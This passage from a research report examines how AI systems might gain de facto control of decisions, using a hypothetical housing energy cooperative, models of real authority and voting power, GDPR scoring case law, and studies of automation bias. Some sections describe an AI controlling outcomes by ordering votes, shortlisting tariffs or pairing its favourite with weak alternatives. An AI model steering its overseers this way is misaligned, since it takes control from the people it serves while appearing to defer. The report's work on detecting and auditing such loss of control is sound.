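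A fall in objections wouldn't prove that control had passed to the AI, since members also stop objecting when they are satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* similarly cautions that deferring to an AI system is not a problem in itself.

### The procedure for changing the rules

The cooperative's members can amend the statutes, replace the AI system or limit its remit. Premise 5 doesn't require the system to block these changes. The system might write the annual report on its own performance, estimate what a replacement would cost, and summarise proposed amendments for members without time to read them. If every estimate made a change look risky, the members might never try one.

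*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why this premise matters. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observes that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The members could lose track of the hourly allocations, and even the details of the tariff, but still decide that no flat should go cold and replace any system that let one go cold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise places the existential danger in people permanently losing the means to revise the arrangements, rather than in AI doing work that people used to do.

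Premise 5 has the least support from real cases. Meta's executives and the Dutch court in the Uber case each overruled an AI enforcer through ordinary procedures. But those systems mostly applied rules and had little part in deciding how anyone could change them.

All five premises are empirical, although premise 2 is close to true by definition, since a task without discretion is just a calculation. Each could be true of some groups but not others.

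| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Groups have to delegate | Similar groups that write their own rules do as well, and don't lose members or business to groups that delegate |
| 2. Delegation leaves discretion | The task has one correct answer, which anyone can recompute |
| 3. Discretion changes outcomes | Members decide the same way when somebody else draws up the options or picks the metrics |
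| 4. People become less able to object | After years of delegation, members still find faults in drafts as often as before, and get them corrected |
| 5. The procedure for change is affected | Members restrict or replace the AI system against its own recommendation |

Some of these tests require a more exact definition of de facto control.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions drift away from human interests once they no longer depend on human participation. They claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, partly because people influence them through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both influences weaken. AI systems may also follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people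 do, and drift in one system can spread to others, for example when companies use their profits to influence regulation. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and write, interpret and enforce laws. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content. They compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can become less responsive to their people. If AI ran the security forces, human officers could no longer block an order by refusing it, and the government could prevent protest more easily. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. People might need still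 more AI to review those systems' decisions.

This is another reason people's objections could fail, and it doesn't depend on anybody's skill. The cooperative currently needs its members' fees and volunteer work. Suppose the AI system earned more by trading the battery's power than the households paid in fees, and also did the volunteers' jobs. A household that withheld its fee or resigned from a committee would then have no leverage. It would still have a vote, which counts whether or not the cooperative needs the voter, as long as somebody enforces the statutes. The thesis therefore needs something like premises 3 and 5 to explain why voting would stop working.

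Rulers have lost real power before while keeping their formal authority. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, asked in an interview how kings who began with absolute power had ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

### Objections to the thesis

Many people would dispute that institutions were well aligned with human interests to begin with. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the thesis, writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that our systems are often terrible at satisfying human preferences. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote. They claim only that some mechanisms create or maintain a degree of alignment, which AI threatens to weaken, not that institutions are just or satisfy people completely.

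The footnote answers the objection but makes the thesis harder to test, because "some degree" of alignment gives no baseline for measuring drift. How much control people lose also depends on who had it before. If two board members had always written the cooperative's tariff, replacing them with an AI system would take little control away from the other households.

The comparison with rentier states provides some evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it kept taxing its citizens.

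The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He also expects rival AI systems to check each other, because he sees no reason for systems in China and America to collude. Mowshowitz replies that the thesis doesn't require AI systems to collude, disobey or have the wrong goals. He thinks it does assume that people will let AI systems act without direct control, because those who don't will lose to those who do. Rivalry could then stop any AI system from taking charge, but people still might not be in charge.

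That is a fair answer about the world economy, if his premise about competition is right. Competition could do more good in a small group. A second AI system that drafted its own tariffs and audited the first one's figures would make it harder for either to control the options, as long as the members read both and the two systems did not share blind spots.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, and so treat people as onlookers. He expects people to notice and organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and as the Writers Guild of America did when it demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a single global slide into disempowerment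 less likely.

Jedlička is right that a model that leaves out people's resistance will exaggerate the danger. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that need. They also suggest that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would organise while institutions still needed them. People would also have less to organise against if the drafting of rules slowly changed hands than if they lost their jobs.

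### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

People worried about losing control to their own organisations long before AI. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that organisations inevitably come to be ruled by a few people. He based it on the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy but was, he thought, no more democratic inside than its conservative rivals.

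Michels's argument begins much like premise 1. In *Oligarchy*, he pointed out that ten thousand members could not regularly meet in one place, and that no speaker could make himself heard if they did, so they had to delegate. Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* that Michels thought leaders who began as volunteers became professionals and then became impossible to remove. They kept control because they knew more than the members, ran the party's newspapers and were better at politics.

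The cooperative's AI system could have all three advantages, since it holds the meter data, writes the notices and reports, and drafts better than any volunteer. But Michels also argued that officials themselves change because they live differently from the members, depend on the party for their income, and come to value its survival above its aims. Software doesn't depend on a salary, so this half of the theory fits a supplier that wants to renew its contract better than it fits the software.

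The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected in a letter of December 1910 that the interests of leaders and members need not conflict. Drochon adds that when the party's leaders gave up revolution for better living conditions, they were doing what ordinary members wanted. An AI system could similarly set every tariff in a way the households like. The households would have lost control but would be no worse off, at least until they wanted something different.

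Another criticism is that Michels made his law true by definition, because he counted any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy. The argument about AI would have the same flaw if every delegation counted as a loss of control.

Michels expected democracy to produce two remedies that would limit rule by the few without ending it: better education and competition between oligarchies. AI that helps people understand their rules is a version of the first, and rival AI systems are a version of the second.

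### What expert civil services show

Elected politicians have long relied on officials who know more than they do, and the politicians have often kept control of policy. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which deals with a similar problem. Government agencies have more expertise than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may not share the goals they were created to serve. The law sets out when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. A cooperative could similarly let its AI system vary prices by up to 10% around the tariff that the members chose, and forbid it to draft amendments to the statutes. The price limit would narrow the discretion in premise 2, and the drafting ban would remove one route to premise 5.

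*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines why such delegation works. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. These checks are partly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. But the checks are not always strong. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European law on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments. Rost also notes that expert bodies tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended.

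Rost argues that a superintelligent regulator would make all of these checks fail together, because each one relies on the overseers' ability to judge the regulator's work. Choosing better metrics might not help, since the regulator could be the only one able to tell whether a metric captured what people cared about. The claim is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when the overseers can no longer judge well enough for the checks to work. Whether a particular AI system has reached that point is an empirical question. The cooperative's tariff is probably safe for now, since a member with a spreadsheet can still recompute a bill. Legislators might not be able to judge a tax code that AI systems rewrote every month.

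## How can de facto control be defined and measured?

Approval records cannot show who controls a decision. Economists have asked who knows enough to choose. Social choice theorists ask whose agreement is enough to settle a vote, and judges have asked whether the people with the final say ever depart from the machine's output. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same group.

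### Who knows enough to choose

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has the formal authority, and an agent, who suggests what to do. In the cooperative, the board is the principal and the AI system is the agent. They face several possible projects that look identical at first. The principal finds out what each project would bring with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Three things can then happen:

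- The principal is informed (probability E) and picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent suggests.
- Only the agent is informed (probability (1 − E)e). The principal approves the agent's suggestion, so the agent has real authority.
- Neither is informed (probability (1 − E)(1 − e)), and they do nothing, because some of the projects are bad enough to make a blind choice unwise.

Suppose the board knows enough to judge 60% of cases for itself, and the AI system can judge 70%. The system in effect decides the cases that it can judge and the board can't, which are 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the total. The board decides 60%, and nobody acts in the other 12%. Some years later, the board can judge only 10% of cases and the system 95%. The system's share is now 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, even though the statutes haven't changed and the board may still overrule any recommendation.

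E could fall this far simply because the board has more to do. In the model, the burden of checking depends on the total amount of checking, so a board that put all its effort into one kind of decision, with E at 0.6, would fall to 0.1 on each if it spread that effort evenly over six. Urgency can also lower E, because when delay is harmful the principal does best to investigate briefly or not at all.

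Trust also reduces checking. Let B be what the principal gains from her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence between them. The principal keeps checking until the cost of a little more checking equals its benefit:

marginal cost of E = (1 − αe)B.

The right-hand side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed or more congruent. If α is 0.9 and the cost of checking rises with the square of E, then improving the AI system from e = 0.7 to e = 0.95 cuts the board's E from 0.6 to about 0.24. The system's share of decisions rises to 0.73. The board checks less because that is its best response to a better adviser, not because its members are lazy or overworked.

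These results depend on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the principal and agent share some interests (α is above zero). This means that the agent's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing, so an uninformed principal is right to approve it. If the AI system's favourite penalties did the cooperative more harm than good, an uninformed board should refuse them all, and the system would have no real authority.

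Congruence also determines whether the shift leaves the members worse off. Their expected gain, as a fraction of the best they could get, is E + (1 − E)eα. When α is 0.9, this gain rises slightly between the two periods, from 0.85 to 0.87, and the board saves a lot of work. When α is 0.5, it falls from 0.74 to 0.53. If we ignore the saved work, the members break even when α is about 0.87. But a board learns about α mainly by checking recommendations, so the less it checks, the less it knows about whether α is high enough to justify checking less.

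Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, so they might say that members with an α of 0.9 had lost no control, as long as they still set the goals. They also point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If a metering fault cut e to 0.5 after the board's E had fallen to 0.1, nobody would know enough to decide in 45% of cases.

The model fits software badly in one respect. A human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him makes less effort to find good projects, so a well-informed boss has more control but gets less initiative from her staff. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss can't stifle that initiative. An AI system collects the same meter readings however often the board overrules it. The cooperative therefore has less reason than an employer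 to limit its checks, though the supplier might put less work into a product whose advice the board kept rejecting.

### Who can settle a vote

The economists' model has one principal and one agent, but groups often decide by voting, and AI systems could in principle hold some of the votes. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes such groups by their decisive coalitions, the sets of participants who can settle a choice by agreeing among themselves. *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2024) gives the formal definition. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members strictly prefer option x to option y, the group prefers x to y. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

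Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways people lose influence. People can drop out of decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain decision-making power (enfranchisement), or AI systems can shape which alternatives reach the people who decide (agenda control). The end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

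If the cooperative gave two of its five board seats to AI systems and decided by majority, any three members would form a minimal coalition. Of the ten possible coalitions, one would be all human, six would contain one AI system, and three would contain both. So nine of the ten would contain an AI, but nine would also contain at least one of any other two members, human or not. All ten would contain a human. The composition of minimal coalitions is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, either with the same board at an earlier date or with a board of the same size and no AI members.

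The two AI members gain power if they always vote together, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each voter could change the result by switching sides. The three people can vote in eight different ways. The AI pair decides the result in the six where the people disagree, and loses only when all three oppose it. Each person can change the result in only two of the eight possible combinations of the other votes. The pair therefore has 6 ÷ (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 50% of the power, although it has 40% of the votes.

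| AI members on a five-seat board | AI share of votes | Minimal coalitions | Independent voters in the smallest one | AI share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, voting independently | 40% | 10 | 3 | 40% |
| Two, always voting together | 40% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Three, voting independently | 60% | 10 | 3 | 60% |
| Three, always voting together | 60% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

When a third AI member votes with the other two, the AI systems go from having half of the power to having all of it. Moon and Boudreaux suggest their metrics partly to detect sudden jumps like this. In the bottom row, which is their end state, the votes of the two remaining people cannot affect the outcome.

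The number of minimal coalitions isn't enough to identify the end state, because a board that requires unanimity also has only one, consisting of everybody. The size and composition of the coalitions matter too. The Banzhaf index is also limited because it treats all voting patterns as equally likely. If the three people agree on nine motions out of ten, the AI pair decides the outcome of only one in ten.

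None of these counts measures deference. If one of the three human members always copies the AI pair's vote, the pair controls three of the five votes and decides everything, even though humans still hold most of the seats. The cooperative's actual AI system has no votes, so it would score zero on every metric based on the statutes, even if the board signed whatever it recommended. Anyone applying the model to such a group would first have to find out which votes are independent.

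### Who chooses the options

The end state resembles the dictator in Arrow's theorem, from social choice theory. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when a finite group ranks three or more options, no method can satisfy three modest-looking conditions at once: if everybody prefers x to y, the group must too; the group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how its members rank those two; and no single member may always get their way. Eastaugh explains a later proof by Kirman and Sondermann, which shows that under the first two conditions the overlap of any two decisive coalitions is itself decisive. In a finite group, one can keep taking overlaps until only the dictator is left.

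This result doesn't apply to majority voting, because the overlap of two majorities need not be a majority. On the five-seat board, two coalitions of three may share only one member, who can't decide anything alone. But the majority's preferences may form a cycle. Suppose the households fall into three groups of about equal size. One prefers tariff X to Y and Y to Z, another prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and the last prefers Z to X and X to Y. Most households then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the meeting votes first on Y against Z and then on the winner against X, it adopts X. If it votes first on Z against X and then on the winner against Y, it adopts Y. An AI system that only arranged the order of the votes could choose the winner without hiding anything.

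Leaving options out is simpler and works without a circle. Suppose there are ten possible tariffs and the AI system puts three of them before the members' meeting. Only people vote, so every decisive coalition consists entirely of people, but the outcome must be one of the three. Ten tariffs make 45 pairs, and the members can settle only the three pairs on the shortlist. The system has already settled another 21 by putting a shortlisted tariff ahead of a discarded one, and the other 21, of two discarded tariffs, never come up.

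The size of the effect depends on what information the AI system has. For simplicity, suppose the meeting votes as if it had one ranking of all ten tariffs, while the system ranks them by an unrelated standard. If the members see all ten, they get their first choice, which has an average rank of 5.5 on the system's list. If they see only the system's top three, the tariff they choose has an average rank of 2 on the system's list and 2.75 on their own.

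A system that can predict the vote could get its top-scoring tariff chosen even more often by pairing it with two that the members like less. This works unless the members rank that tariff ninth or tenth, so it would succeed 80% of the time. Software that learned from past meetings how to get its drafts approved might start choosing weak alternatives without being designed to.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI excluded. To measure it, the cooperative would need a record of the discarded tariffs and some way to learn how members would have voted on them. It would also need to know whether anyone can add to the shortlist. If a few households can put a discarded tariff back, the AI system can't exclude anything those households know about and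 want.

### When a score counts as the decision

Aghion and Tirole suggested that researchers could find evidence of real authority in court judgments. European data protection law has since produced a good deal of such evidence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could easily avoid this rule if all it had to do was have a person sign each automated decision.

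The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the data, calling the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In this report's terms, that argument relied on the lenders' formal authority.

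The CJEU broke Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, so the argument was mostly about whether a score could be a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that if a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the decision.

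It also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacked the information. The same gap could arise in the cooperative if the board blamed the AI system for a penalty and the supplier replied that the board had imposed it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, a factual finding about lenders turned the score into a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and mere information when another does, so someone has to prove which it is in each case. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, German courts disagreed about how to prove this. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had determined the outcome unless SCHUFA could show otherwise,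 and the one in Leipzig thought an abstract risk was enough. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific evidence that the score had determined the particular refusal, which is hard for a rejected applicant to get because the lender has the file.

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided largely with the consumers. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had set the standard of proof too high and ordered the court in Dresden to rehear four cases. SCHUFA must also explain how it weighs each type of data.

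De facto control is easier to prove when the decision process leaves a record. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process in 2025 and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. It also treated the score from the credit agency KSV1870 as an automated decision in its own right.

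An AI system may still have de facto control when a person is part of the process. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test as whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and connects Article 22 of the GDPR with an €825 million fine for Uber. A Dutch court had already found that Uber's staff reviews of deactivated drivers were little more than symbolic.

A score can still be lawful when it is found to determine the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Germany has used the last of these exceptions. A new section of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, creates an exception for scoring, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*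 (2026), a position paper from the country's data protection authorities. A legislature can thus knowingly allow a machine to have de facto control of a decision. People still have a right to an explanation. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain which factors had produced a score of 85.96%.

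One limitation of the legal test as a general measure of control over rules is that Article 22 protects individuals only against decisions about them. It might cover a penalty against flat 12, if the penalty were serious enough, but probably not a new tariff for all forty flats. An AI system could write every rule in the cooperative without making a decision that Article 22 regulates.

"Almost all cases" is also ambiguous evidence. Banks would refuse just as many applicants with low scores if loan officers examined each one and independently reached the same conclusion. The CJEU didn't need to determine whether officers were following the score or independently agreeing with it, because it wanted to protect applicants from unexplained scores. But anyone who wants to know whether people are still in control needs to make that distinction.

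### Override rates, time and scope

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. He is more interested in trends than in single readings. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation and tests of whether people could take decisions back.

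Override rates are the most tempting of these indicators because they are easy to calculate. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why they are hard to interpret. The principal overrules the agent only if she is informed and the two want different things. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same project, and the override rate is

share of recommendations overruled = E(1 − α).

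Suppose two boards each overrule 6% of their AI system's recommendations. The first knows enough to judge 60% of cases and disagrees with its system 10% of the time, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The second knows enough to judge only 10% of cases and would disagree with its system 60% of the time if it could judge them all, which gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The second board therefore approves many recommendations that it would reject if it understood them.

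A falling rate is also hard to interpret. The AI system may have improved, or the board may have stopped checking. Often both will be true, because a better system gives the board a good reason to check less.

Low override rates can have other causes too. Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate may not make a proposal that he knows will be rejected. An AI system that learned from past rejections might likewise recommend only what the board was sure to accept, in which case the low rate would be a sign of the board's power. A well-informed principal may also let small matters pass and step in only on important ones, which isn't blind approval. And if reversing a decision would itself cause losses, the principal will overrule it only when leaving it alone would cause larger ones.

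One way to tell deference from good advice is to plant some bad recommendations. Over a year, the cooperative could have an outsider add twenty false penalty recommendations to the board's papers, each contradicted by the meter log. If the board approved any, the outsider would cancel those penalties before they took effect. An informed board would reject every planted recommendation, so the share the board actually rejects estimates E. The first board should catch about twelve of the twenty, and the second about two. The cooperative could then use the estimate of E and the board's ordinary override rate to estimate α.

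This test would make the board look more attentive than it is if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, or if the board were told when to expect them. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but that would be enough to distinguish 60% from 10%, which no number of ordinary approvals could do.

Time per decision is most useful for setting an upper limit on how many cases reviewers could have checked. If it takes ten minutes to compare a flagged household with the meter log, and the board spends an hour on forty flags, it can have checked at most six. E is then no higher than 0.15, and with e at 0.95 the AI system decides at least 81% of the cases. A similar calculation would work for the 1,083 regulatory sections that HUD reportedly decided on in under two weeks, if we knew how many reviewers there were and how long a proper review takes. Long meetings are much weaker evidence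 that cases were checked, because a board can spend an evening discussing a recommendation without opening the log.

The decisions within an AI system's scope are easy to list, but counting them is misleading. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes who carries out a task from who governs it by setting the goals and criteria, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. A person can keep all of these powers while an AI system does most of the searching and calculating, or can do much of the work by hand but follow the system's framing of the problem throughout. Ru's framework is theoretical and includes no measurements, but the distinction is easy to apply to the cooperative. The AI system's 350,000 hourly allocations a year probably matter less than one annual choice of which three tariffs to put to a vote.

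Planted errors don't help with that choice, because no log shows which tariff is correct. Members could instead record what they want from a tariff before they see any drafts, and afterwards compare the result with their notes. Boudreaux has a similar habit of writing down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

A stricter test would vary the agenda. The cooperative could divide the households at random, show twenty of them the AI system's shortlist and the other twenty all ten tariffs, and ask both groups to vote. The shortlist would be changing the outcome if the second group regularly chose a tariff that was not on it, and only saving people time if both groups chose the same tariff. With twenty households in each group, a single comparison could easily mislead, so the cooperative would have to repeat the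 test over several tariff votes or pool its results with other buildings.

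## Do people keep control when they review an AI system's decisions?

Several groups of researchers have tested human reviewers by giving them AI advice that contained known errors, and the cooperative could test its board in much the same way. Reviewers did best when they could compare the advice with the original documents. Professional experience and general training in AI helped less than one might hope.

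### Advice that reviewers could check

When a company sues somebody over a debt and gets no response, an American court can grant the company a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

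Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant from a large language model. It marks each of seven legal requirements as satisfied or not, and links its explanation to the relevant passage or table in the court papers. Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers chose at random which students could use the assistant.

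The students who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. In 18 of the reviews, the company asked the court for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, while students without it caught 11. Students with the assistant also caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

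The students had more time than court staff do, so the assistant might help less, or mislead more, in a busy court. But the court's existing reviews, done without an AI system, already let through requests with serious defects. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the audit covered.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial in working courts, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches the country's statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the control group took only the general course. In districts with the median share of judges from the first group, courts resolved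 about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% above the average, and appeals fell slightly.

These judges asked the chatbot for help with their own decisions and did not have to approve decisions it had made. The targeted training also led them to use it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. That is encouraging, but appeals are an indirect measure of quality, because a litigant who doesn't notice an error has no reason to appeal. The figures don't measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the judges caught.

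### Advice that reviewers could not judge

The results were worse for caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food assistance. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without help, and the other 94 saw a suggestion with each question. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct, though the caseworkers may have taken them for live chatbot output.

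Caseworkers in the control group, who saw no chatbot suggestions, answered 49% of the questions correctly. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, accuracy rose to 76%. But on four easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% with no suggestion to about 30% with a wrong one.

Caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was, with a correlation of 0.04 between its actual accuracy and their estimates of it. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Someone who saw only the rejection rate might have mistaken this for careful review. The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

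The caseworkers had no court papers to consult, and the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools. These limits probably explain part of the difference between their results and the law students', although the two experiments differed in other ways too. In an office, a caseworker could look up the rule if she had time and suspected something was wrong.

In another trial, doctors made less accurate diagnoses when an AI system's recommendations contained errors, even though they could check other sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors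 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 14 points lower on diagnosis than the doctors who received error-free recommendations. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which doctors could choose whether to read AI recommendations, and about 70% did. The trial shows that a doctor's right to ignore bad advice offers limited protection. Because every doctor had access to the AI advice, the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

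Warnings about particular cases may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The light's colour came from the average rating of three other AI models, so these doctors were relying partly on other AI systems to judge this one. If all four models made the same mistake, a green light could make doctors more likely to accept it.

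Reviewers may also recognise a problem but have little reason to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from a system designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. They rejected almost half of the recommendations, but this did not prevent discrimination because they didn't reject the discriminatory ones in particular. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

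### Earlier research on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found strong effects in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

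In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required or encouraged people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people generally can't do the job the policies give them. He also thought the policies did harm, because a nominal human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and blame front-line staff for the results. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it, and to submit that evidence to public review.

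Some experiments have found that people, including civil servants, are no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a simulated personnel decision about teachers, using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence.

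In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whatever the advice's source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made them more alert to discrimination. If reviewers are most persuaded by advice that confirms what they already believe, they will be worst at catching the errors they share with the system.

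American judges often override statistical risk scores when they decide whom to release before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that only about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm's predictions by doing so. Those judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating details of the alleged offence. The other judges also had control of their decisions, in that they could and did depart from the score, but when they did, their predictions were mostly worse than the algorithm's.

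### Loss of skill

Apart from the trial of JudgeGPT, most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. A reviewer who works with an AI system for years might also lose the knowledge needed to correct it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people maintain this knowledge by doing the work the system now does for them, so as the system improves and takes over more of that work, they become less able to notice when it fails. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure skill loss, but other sources do.

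Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Patients and timing were not randomly assigned, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

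An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey suggests the design of the system matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some students an ordinary chatbot during maths practice. These students solved 48% more problems in practice than the control group, but scored 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely avoided the harm. Learning a skill is different from keeping one, but a cooperative would face both problems whenever new members joined its board.

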